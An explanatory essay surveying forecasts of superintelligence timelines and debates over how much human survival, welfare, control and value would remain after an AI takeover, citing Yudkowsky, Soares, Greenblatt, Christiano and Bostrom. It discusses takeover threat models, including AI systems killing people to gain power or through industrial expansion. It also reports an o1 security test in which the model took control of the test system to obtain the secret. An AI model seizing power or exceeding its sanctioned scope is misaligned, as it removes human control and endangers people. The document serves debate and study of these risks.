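# Timelines to superintelligence and what humans would keep after the transition

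## What is being forecast and what people could keep

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including science, programming, persuasion and strategy. Nobody has built it yet, though several large companies are trying. People who study it disagree on two linked questions: how soon it could arrive, and how much of what people value would be left afterwards. The transition from today's systems to superintelligence is the period in which AI systems go from assisting people to being more capable than them at nearly everything.

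People disagree partly because they expect different futures and partly because they define their terms loosely. For example, two forecasters who both name 2027 may have different events in mind, and people who expect exactly the same future may call it survival or ruin, depending on what they count as survival.

### Milestones, timelines and takeoff

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path to superintelligence into milestones, each with a test. The tests below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation of AI progress. Members of the group later restated two of the milestones in terms of whom a company would rather employ. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) does this for the automated coder, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does it for the superhuman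 AI researcher.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI that a leading AI company would keep even at the price of dismissing all its human software engineers | On 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | On 1% of the computing power, the AI matches a staff whose every member chooses and interprets experiments as well as the company's best researcher; it also passes the coding test |
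| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The AI could do the same jobs, at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

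The first two tests compare AI with people who have no AI to help them. An automated coder can therefore exist while engineers working with AI still outperform the AI alone, and a company that has one may have good reason to keep its engineers. The third test requires only that the AI be able to do any tenth of the jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. Top-expert-dominating AI could therefore arrive while most office workers still have their jobs.

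The threshold for superintelligence takes some arithmetic. The group imagines an unlimited population of people trained for a task and places each level of ability by its distance *s* from the median, in standard deviations. Superintelligence begins where

*s*(superintelligence) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median professional)].

If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is 8 above the best human, at 12. No population that could fit on Earth would produce a person at that level by chance. The forecasters call their conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else very rough, so the last two milestones are less certain than the first two.

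A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence, and people mostly disagree about how long it will last. The two need separate treatment because they depend on different things. Until AI research is automated, progress depends heavily on people, chips and money. After that, much depends on whether AI systems get better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas get harder to find. Simulations by the AI Futures Project ranged from a takeoff lasting some months to one that stalled until more computing power arrived. Two people can therefore agree on the month when the first superhuman AI researcher will appear and still disagree by many years about when superintelligence will follow.

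### Which event the date belongs to

In November 2026, Mother Jones reported three warnings in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, expected the "intelligence explosion", in which AI research accelerates itself, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

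The three forecasts are about different things. Kokotajlo gave a date for a change in how AI companies do research, which the public might not notice at first. Christiano gave a date for harm to the public, which he presented as a serious possibility rather than the expected course. Cotra estimated when AI would reach a particular capability, and described her inference as naive. According to the magazine, most people in the same circles still think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years off than a few months.

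Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, has sorted the candidates. People who talk about timelines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, may mean the time until any of these:

- an AI system with some particular capability
- some impact on the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out
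- AI running AI research with people effectively out of the loop
- a visible takeover, with AI systems clearly in charge
- the death of everyone

These events could happen years apart. If AI systems quietly gained a decisive position, the point of no return would come well before anyone saw a takeover, and a takeover might kill nobody. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and passing the point of no return that year possible but unlikely. Mowshowitz would sound close to Kokotajlo if quoted only on the first estimate, and fairly calm if quoted only on the second.

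Small changes in a survey question's wording can shift the answers by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first.

Forecasts also depend on conditions that headlines omit. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters conceded that they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had assumed one thing while their supplementary notes implied the other. Their dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a pause would delay the actual date without proving the forecast wrong.

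### Four measures of what people keep

The simplest measure is how many of the people now alive survive the transition and how long they live after it. The baseline already includes about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and superintelligence might prevent most of them.

Welfare is how well those people live. Human control is their ability to decide their collective future. Disempowerment is the loss of that control, and it can happen to people who stay healthy, rich and content. The last measure, the share of attainable value, is how good the long-run future is as a fraction of the best future anyone could feasibly bring about, so it covers far more than the people now alive.

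That best future is very large, because a civilisation with advanced technology need not stay on one planet. All the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use is often called the cosmic endowment. It is limited because space is expanding, so even a traveller at the speed of light could never reach places past a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. About 95% of the galaxies now visible lie outside it, but it still contains some 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10²¹ stars (a billion trillion).

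In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that the size of that region gives standard utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible, more reason to avoid catastrophe than to hurry. If the region could support an immense number of happy lives, each year of delay in settling it means that some of those lives never happen. But they are a small fraction of the total, all of which would be lost in a catastrophe.

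In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leans toward the opposite conclusion, that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting to get superintelligence soon. The two conclusions differ mainly in whose interests they count. Bostrom's later paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without some radical change, they will almost certainly die from ageing, so waiting is dangerous for them too. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later, and on that view human extinction outweighs nearly everything else. The lives and welfare of people now alive are the natural measures for the person-affecting view, and the share of attainable value is the natural measure for the impersonal one. Control does not fit neatly with either view, since some people want it for its own sake and others want it because they doubt that anything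 else is safe without it.

### How much would be "okay"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, set a threshold for the last measure in a prediction-market question, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. An outcome counts as "okay" if it secures at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing humans do not die or suffer any other awful fate. The maximum is what humanity could have had if superintelligence had faithfully carried out what people would want with more knowledge and reflection.

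Critics of the threshold ask why 20% should be okay when 0.00002%, a millionth as much, is not. If value rises in proportion to resources, 0.00002% of the affectable universe is still about 4,000 galaxies, or some 25,000 stars for each person now alive. Most people would be delighted with that. The critics add that warning the public that AI will very probably end badly is misleading if "badly" includes humans flourishing across thousands of galaxies.

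Defenders of a high threshold answer that both figures feel infinite today only because nobody can picture either. Someone would have reason to complain if they learned that their life could have been a million times better and that somebody else had decided the difference didn't matter. This is a fair point about scale, but it doesn't justify the number 20, which is a personal choice rather than the result of a calculation. It also doesn't count against the person-affecting view, on which a person alive today would have most of what matters long before they had a thousand galaxies.

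### One future, scored four ways

Suppose AI systems take power without anyone's consent but kill nobody. They keep everyone on Earth comfortable, with good food, good medicine and no wars, and use the rest of the reachable universe for purposes of their own that have no value to anyone else. The table compares this future with one in which they kill everybody.

| Measure | AI systems rule and keep people comfortable | AI systems kill everyone |
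|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people | All of roughly 8 billion survive | None survive |
| Welfare of existing people | Better than today for most | None |
| Human control | None over the collective future | None |
| Share of attainable value | About 10⁻²¹ at most | 0 |

The bottom left figure comes from giving people the whole Sun, one star out of at least 10²¹. That share is about 200 billion billion times smaller than Yudkowsky's threshold, so the outcome is not "okay", although it fully meets the condition about existing humans. On control, people might still elect mayors and run schools, but they could not vote to take back Mars, and their comfort would last only as long as the AI systems chose to provide it.

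A person who counts lives and welfare sees a comfortable takeover as the opposite of extinction and calls it survival, perhaps even a good result. A person who counts the share of attainable value finds the two outcomes equal to twenty decimal places and calls both a near-total loss. Neither is wrong about the facts, but they can report very different risks of disaster. If both gave the comfortable takeover a 50% chance and extinction 10%, the first could report a 10% risk and the second 60%.

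The tiny share depends heavily on each of two assumptions. The first is that value grows in proportion to resources. If each additional galaxy adds less value than the last, a happy Earth may already hold a sizeable part of the value attainable. The second is that the AI systems' goals are worthless. The systems might instead fill the universe with cheerful conscious life, which Yudkowsky's question lists among the routes to an okay outcome and which traders on the market priced at about 3%. Whether AI systems would give up even the few resources needed to keep people alive is a separate dispute.

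### Where the question came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added a social reason to the technical ones in a 1993 paper for NASA. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts his argument that the advantage of being first would be so great that people would stop at nothing to build such a machine. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the exponential improvement of technology to predict that human and machine intelligence would merge in the mid-2040s, and that intelligence would then spread from Earth and saturate the universe. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) focuses on the danger rather than the date, and describes in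 detail how a superintelligent agent might emerge, behave and threaten humanity.

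## The pessimists' case that almost nothing survives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect close to the worst result on all four measures. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill every human. In earlier essays, each also argued that it would leave the rest of the reachable universe almost worthless. These are separate claims, since an AI could kill everyone and then fill the galaxies with something good.

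### From training to extinction

The argument starts with how developers make AI. They train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, using a procedure called gradient descent. This changes the numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves the results on the training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. Nobody writes a modern system's behaviour line by line, so nobody can simply look up what it will pursue.

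Gradient descent also responds only to what a system does, so it doesn't distinguish between goals that would produce the same good behaviour during training. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat well given the food available to them. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and the small gap between what they enjoyed and what kept them healthy became large. Similarly, an AI system trained to be helpful may have goals that match helpfulness only in situations like those in its training. MIRI's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* adds that a system trained to predict birds doesn't become a bird, and that one trained to seem friendly probably won't stay friendly once it can invent technology and create new options for itself.

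Evolution may be the wrong comparison, since nobody was supervising it. Paul Christiano has suggested comparing training to selective breeding instead. If the smartest friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness and kept checking the results, Christiano thinks the method would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. That would seriously weaken this step of the argument. Tests of how trained models behave can help settle which comparison is closer.

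Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a very intelligent system to notice that its goals are silly and change them, because they accept what philosophers call orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky's reason, as quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, so reality "hits back" when false beliefs lead a system to make bad predictions. Nothing similar corrects a goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips can predict the weather as well as one whose goal is justice. Carlsmith points out that this assumes there are no moral facts that would move any sufficiently careful thinker, so people who believe in such facts have a reason to reject the argument.

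The next step is instrumental convergence, which means that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and removing threats. Soares illustrated it with an imaginary time machine that does not think. The machine carries out a random series of actions. If the future does not turn out to be full of paperclips, it resets time and tries another series. The only future that lasts is one in which machinery spreads through space making paperclips. That machinery must be well defended, since otherwise somebody would have stopped it and the time machine would have reset.

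A superintelligence with almost any goal would therefore have reason to get rid of people, because they use matter and energy that it could use for its own goal, and because they might switch it off or build a rival. The claim in the book's title also assumes that the system would not spare people even if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

### Why losing one value could cost everything

Yudkowsky's argument about the rest of the universe is older than the book. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail. He supported this by imagining minds that have nearly all human values but lack one.

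The first mind lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but puts no value on experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this last mind is possible. In a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would matter most. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just those three, people might want to be friends with it.

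The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. If they add up, a future that lacks one of ten equal parts loses a tenth of its worth, but if they multiply, it loses all of it. Yudkowsky thinks some parts multiply, though not all.

Some readers objected that any capable mind would get bored, because a system that does science or builds spaceships has to explore and will fail if it gets stuck repeating itself. Yudkowsky answers that such a system would explore only as much as is useful. Once it had found the best method of achieving its goal, it would keep using that method forever. People want novelty even when it has stopped being useful, and he sees this as an accident of evolution that most other minds would not share.

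### Cosmopolitan value

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this view is prejudice in favour of humans, though it can sound that way. Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like people and enjoy things he could not understand. Soares believes that machines can be people, that digital people deserve the same respect as biological ones, and that the best future would probably look alien to anyone alive today. Both fear instead that the future will be dull. They use "paperclips" as shorthand for anything pointless that a misaligned superintelligence might make in enormous quantities, though Soares prefers the term "molecular squiggles".

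The pessimists judge outcomes by cosmopolitan value, which counts what is good in any mind's life, however unlike a human that mind is. It is not an average of everybody's goals, since an average would also give weight to the goal of making paperclips. A cosmopolitan should prefer a galaxy settled by friendly, peculiar aliens to one that a machine turns into paperclips.

Soares also argues that this tolerance is a human value, which other minds may lack. He imagines ant-like aliens who trade with people only because they can't kill them. He thinks people should still be fair to the aliens and protect any weaker species the aliens threaten, whether or not anyone thanks them. But if neither the aliens nor a misaligned AI cares about other minds, nobody will look after those minds once humans are gone.

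Soares also expects that a random alien species would produce a better future than a misaligned superintelligence. Evolution selects creatures for leaving descendants, often while living in societies, so aliens may well care about something people would recognise, such as their young. Developers train AI systems to be as capable as possible as fast as possible, and Soares sees less reason to expect that process to produce similar concerns. He calls this very uncertain, since humans are the only example anyone has.

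### From slightly different to worthless

The weakest step in the argument is from "not exactly our values" to "nothing of value". Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's imaginary minds each lack a whole value, which is a special kind of error. An AI system might instead have every human value in slightly the wrong proportions.

Even if values multiply, a system that weights them slightly wrong can do far better than one that leaves a value out. Suppose that the worth of a future is √(*x* × *y*), where *x* and *y* are the shares of resources that go to two things people care about. The best split is half and half, which gives 0.5. A system that splits them 40 to 60 gets √0.24, or about 0.49, which is 98% of the best result, while a system that gives nothing to one of them gets zero.

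Pessimists answer that errors may lie in the definitions rather than the proportions. Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and expects the value to fall rapidly as the bytes change. A powerful system would look for whatever satisfies the wrong description using the fewest resources, which could be something that contains no happiness.

Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Let *V* be the true value of an option and *P* the slightly wrong measure that the system maximises, both in standard deviations from the average. Among ordinary options the two have a correlation of *r*. If the same pattern held everywhere, with both normally distributed, then

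expected *V*, given that *P* = *p*, would be *r* × *p*.

With *r* = 0.9, an option that scores 10 on the wrong measure would still have an expected true value of 9. Fragility requires the much stronger claim that the link disappears among extreme options, so that the option with the highest *P* is no better than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight and that its defenders need to explain when and why the link would break.

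Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument also applies to humans. Some of his own friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no contact with reality, and Yudkowsky thinks either would make the future worthless. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible and those who only want to prevent suffering agree on most everyday questions, but at the extreme the first want a universe full of bliss and the second might prefer an empty one. If tiny differences in values are fatal, most people are "paperclippers" to each other. Carlsmith takes this to the absurd conclusion that I could safely trust only my present self to rule the universe, since even reading another book might change my mind.

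The usual reply is that people would come to agree if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky calls what they would then want coherent extrapolated volition. In a discussion of Soares's views, one defender of the idea predicted that working it out from a single brain would give the same final answers as working it out from everyone's, partly because satisfying selfish wishes would take few of the universe's resources and leave the rest for other minds. Carlsmith calls such convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If human wishes can be satisfied with so few resources, an AI system's might be too.

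I think this objection defeats the general claim, but not every version of it. A future that many different people would call good must leave room for some differences in values, so getting values slightly wrong cannot always be fatal. But two humans share a body plan, a brain structure and a long history, and a trained network may differ from either of them much more than they differ from each other. The pessimists' conclusion therefore depends on how much the network differs from humans, which we cannot measure with thought experiments.

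The pessimists' case also depends on one set of goals controlling everything, with no one able to correct mistakes. The review *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares still sound as if they are picturing a sudden takeoff, although their book tries to rely on a broader picture. If many people and AI systems kept some power, one system's mistakes would not necessarily determine what happens in every galaxy.

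Other critics mainly want more evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose work on AI the pessimists criticise, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. Byrnes writes in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* that almost everyone who studies language models rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the current path leads straight to a ruthless superintelligence unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. Many of these researchers are worried too, but they tend to see the danger in races between developers, careless programmers or malicious users.

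### Soares's scale of futures

In 2022 Soares argued in an essay that superintelligence is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient. He and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven classes and gave each a probability under different conditions. Soares described the numbers as rough, unstable and off the cuff.

The first two columns of numbers give his odds, as percentages, for a world in which people somehow never build superintelligence. The first assumes that nobody ever conquers them, and the second allows for aliens. The last column gives one reader's estimates for a misaligned superintelligence.

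| Class | Meaning | No superintelligence, no conquest | No superintelligence, aliens possible | Misaligned superintelligence (a reader) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of attainable value | 14% | 3% | 0% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 21% | 0% |
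| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 15% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% | 60% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% | 30% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% | About 0% | 0% |

Soares is therefore fairly optimistic about people, giving them an 82% chance of some kind of utopia if nothing stopped them. His second column is worse because he thinks people without superintelligence would probably lose the universe to somebody else. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower them and a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would.

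People with a superintelligence that does what they would ideally want belong near the top of the scale almost by definition. Soares is highly confident that a misaligned superintelligence belongs in Unconscious Meh, partly because he doubts such systems would be conscious. He gives about a 90% chance that, if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

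The reader in the last column was surprised by that confidence, and would have split the probability about evenly between Unconscious Meh and Weak Dystopia before taking other people's views into account. Developers often train AI to predict humans, so a misaligned system might end up with distorted goals involving people. It could then create conscious beings and treat them terribly. Another participant replied that a conscious mind is complicated, and that far more of the things such a system might make would be unconscious. The disagreement matters even if a misaligned AI would certainly be a disaster, because nobody would suffer in a universe without conscious beings.

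These numbers are hard to compare with other people's. Only Strong Utopia is defined by a fixed share of attainable value, while Weak Utopia could cover anything from just under 95% to a tiny fraction of it. Another reader gave up on estimating probabilities because it wasn't clear whose idea of value to use. That reader was advised to use their own, so two people could give the same percentage and mean different things by it.

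### A ban, but not forever

Yudkowsky and Soares care much more about what superintelligence would do than about when it will arrive. On PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd*, Soares recalled that the publisher wanted the book's subtitle to say that superhuman AI "will" kill us all. He and Yudkowsky fought for "would" because people can still change course, which is also why the title starts with "if". The publisher's description allows for "years or decades", and their argument would be the same either way. A later date would help only if someone used the extra time to learn how to give such a system the right goals.

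They therefore want governments to stop the work. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes their proposal as an immediate ban on all research into making AI more capable, lifted only in some distant future when the situation looks more promising. MIRI's Technical Governance Team helped with a draft treaty that accompanies the book. A fixed end date would make little sense on their view, because if it came before anyone had solved the problem, the danger would be the same as today.

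In 2022 Soares had a different plan, which was to use one of the first very capable AI systems to control the spread of AI. AI is software and spreads easily, and he knew of no better way to control its spread. He called aiming an AI at that one task the "easy" alignment problem, and aiming it at anything people might want the "hard" one. The plan was meant to give humanity as long as it needed to solve the hard problem. A treaty would serve the same purpose without anyone having to trust an early AI system.

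Soares thinks a permanent ban on superintelligence would be a tragedy because, even in the good futures in his table, unaided human minds would get far less out of the universe than a well-aimed superintelligence could. On an impersonal view, a delay of some decades would lose very little by comparison, though Bostrom's response to the book focuses on the harm of delay to people alive now.

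## The case that people survive a takeover but lose the future

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, averaging over all the ways a takeover could go. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

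Greenblatt is much closer to the pessimists on measures other than deaths. People who survived a takeover would still have lost control, and he expects AI systems to make much worse use of the reachable universe. He doubts that expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people rather than 90% should change anyone's actions very much.

### How a takeover could kill people

Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems, which no group of humans controls, seizing effectively all the power of the civilisation that began on Earth. This excludes cases where AI systems buy power from people and mostly honour the deals, which is closer to the peaceful bargaining Matthew Barnett expects. It also excludes futures in which digital copies of human minds hold an appreciable share of power.

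His broad definition of death includes changing people without their consent in ways they would find as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brains so they approve of the AI. It also includes scanning someone's brain and running the mind on a computer ("uploading"), unless the person agrees or would accept it on reflection. Extinction means that a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

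The likeliest cause of extinction is industry. AI systems with all the power would probably build factories and power plants at enormous speed, which could boil the oceans, use up the living world as raw material or take the whole planet apart. Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that this would kill everyone if the AI systems had no reason to prevent it. But he gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. They might be too impatient to wait, or locked in a race with each other, or they might never get round to such a tiny priority. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

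0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

He then adjusts for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of all resources, and for the possibility that AI systems don't want rapid growth. This leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

AI systems might also kill people to take over. A slight motive to spare people would hardly matter here, because a system willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them would not accept even a one-in-a-million lower chance of getting the rest. Greenblatt's estimate for killings of this kind is fairly low, partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Readers discussing the *Notes* objected that coup leaders want people to rule over and need other countries to trade with, while an AI with enough robots would need neither and might release an engineered virus to get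 rid of its only intelligent opponents. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI could often gain power slowly without it. He concedes that mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue systems, since only one of them has to benefit from a pandemic.

The last possibility is that training leaves AI systems with distorted goals about people that make them actively want to kill. Greenblatt thinks such goals would probably become less specific as the systems reflected on them.

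| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Killing to gain or keep power | No figure | 5%* | 25%* |
| A wish to kill people | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| All causes | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

*If industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

The total comes from adding extinction to the deaths in the other 75% of takeovers, where Greenblatt expects 35% of people to die on average:

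0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

These results depend heavily on the 85% probability that AI systems would care at least a little. One reader of the notes put that probability at no more than 10–15%. At 12.5%, the first calculation gives 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.10, so before any adjustments, industrial expansion would kill most people in about nine takeovers out of ten. Someone can therefore accept Greenblatt's whole method and still reach a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's.

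### The price of sparing people

Greenblatt thinks the main drawback of keeping people alive, for AI systems, would be delay. They could build at full speed until they were about to make the planet uninhabitable, then pause to move everyone into shelters. He expects the pause to last less than a month, and thinks it would very probably last less than a year.

Toby Ord calculates that the expansion of space puts about three galaxies out of reach with each year of delay, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would therefore lose one part in 60 billion. Leaving the Earth itself in good condition would require a longer delay, though Greenblatt still estimates the loss at less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth. He has also given a more cautious estimate, that keeping people alive and happy would take less than a millionth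 of all resources.

Some accelerationists make a simpler argument, that the Solar System is so big that superintelligences would have no need of the Earth. Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a hole for the Earth. The hole's share of the sunlight is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. With *R* as the Earth's radius and *d* as its distance from the Sun,

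π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. An agent that gains nothing by giving up even a small amount does slightly better by keeping it. Yudkowsky adds that if a superintelligence did want to keep people alive, it would need very little of the Solar System's energy to do so. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

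People might hope to trade their work for sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after people invented cars, but the work of many horses was now worth less than the hay they ate. People would be safe only if they could do more with the Earth's sunlight, by the superintelligence's standards, than it could.

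Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for a superintelligence so easygoing that it stopped after collecting a few gigawatts. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count that as a failure and build another. He also expects training on hard problems to make AIs persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program and steal a secret, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found a way to control the system running the test and started a new copy of the program with a command that revealed the secret. An easygoing AI might also build a harder-working one to save itself effort.

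Greenblatt does not dispute that AI systems would need a reason to keep people alive, even if doing so took few resources. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely the systems are to have one, either because they care about people or because someone else rewards them for keeping people alive.

### Slight care

Paul Christiano bases his argument that AI might care slightly about humans on how people treat weaker creatures. People kill cows when it helps them get something else they want, but most would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. The pessimists seem confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which would make it at least a million times less kind than the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed.

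Human kindness could be an unusual case. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that encouraged it, such as the need to trade favours. Christiano replies that if so many separate things can produce kindness, it probably isn't rare. AI systems have their own influences towards kindness, since they learn by imitating people and developers reward them for being helpful. A mind with many loosely related preferences also has many chances to include a little kindness, and that small amount would hinder its performance so little that training would put almost no pressure on it to disappear. Christiano accepts that long training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually eliminate it. He still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

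Soares's main reply is that an AI could care about people in many ways, most of which would not help them. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend it helping fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. An AI might similarly prefer to change people. Or it might grant their every wish, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes consulting those you are helping, and stopping if they consider your help no better than murder. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

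A separate objection is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples.

At the scale of the universe, people's survival depends on whether an AI would give up a fixed amount to save them or a fraction of what it has. Suppose saving them delays the AI's expansion by a month, which loses it about a quarter of a galaxy, or more than 10 billion stars. An AI that would give up only a fixed amount, say a thousand stars, lets them die. An AI that would give up to a billionth of whatever it has can save everyone and stay far below its limit, because a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies.

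Greenblatt means the second kind of caring. He finds it natural because people often care this way. Even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that this describes humans and groups that compromise between competing interests, but not a system trained to maximise something. They suspect that a mind which ignored the difference between one galaxy and twenty would be worse at many other things too. Greenblatt agrees that an AI would not spare people if it cared only about the final arrangement of matter and valued that arrangement in proportion to the amount of matter in it. The 85% figure therefore depends on the AI having a particular structure of preferences as well as some kindness.

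Even an AI with the right structure might have many other small concerns, such as protecting whales and chimpanzees as much as people, which would take far more resources, or redesigning the Earth for some purpose that leaves no room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, that acting nicely 95% of the time does not necessarily make an AI 95% nice. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts that some horses survived the arrival of cars because people enjoy having them around. An AI would also spare people if it enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make out of their atoms, but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

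### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them if somebody else offered it something in return. The proposed trading partners include aliens it might meet in space and parties it could never meet. The latter would have to rely on acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each predict what the other would do and act as though they had made a deal.

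David Matolcsi turned this idea into a detailed plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). In his plan, a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, settles a large part of the universe, and then runs many simulations of civilisations about to build AI. The simulations are realistic enough that a young AI cannot tell it is in one. If the simulated AI takes over and permanently commits itself to leaving the people on Earth alone, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at best a computer to live on.

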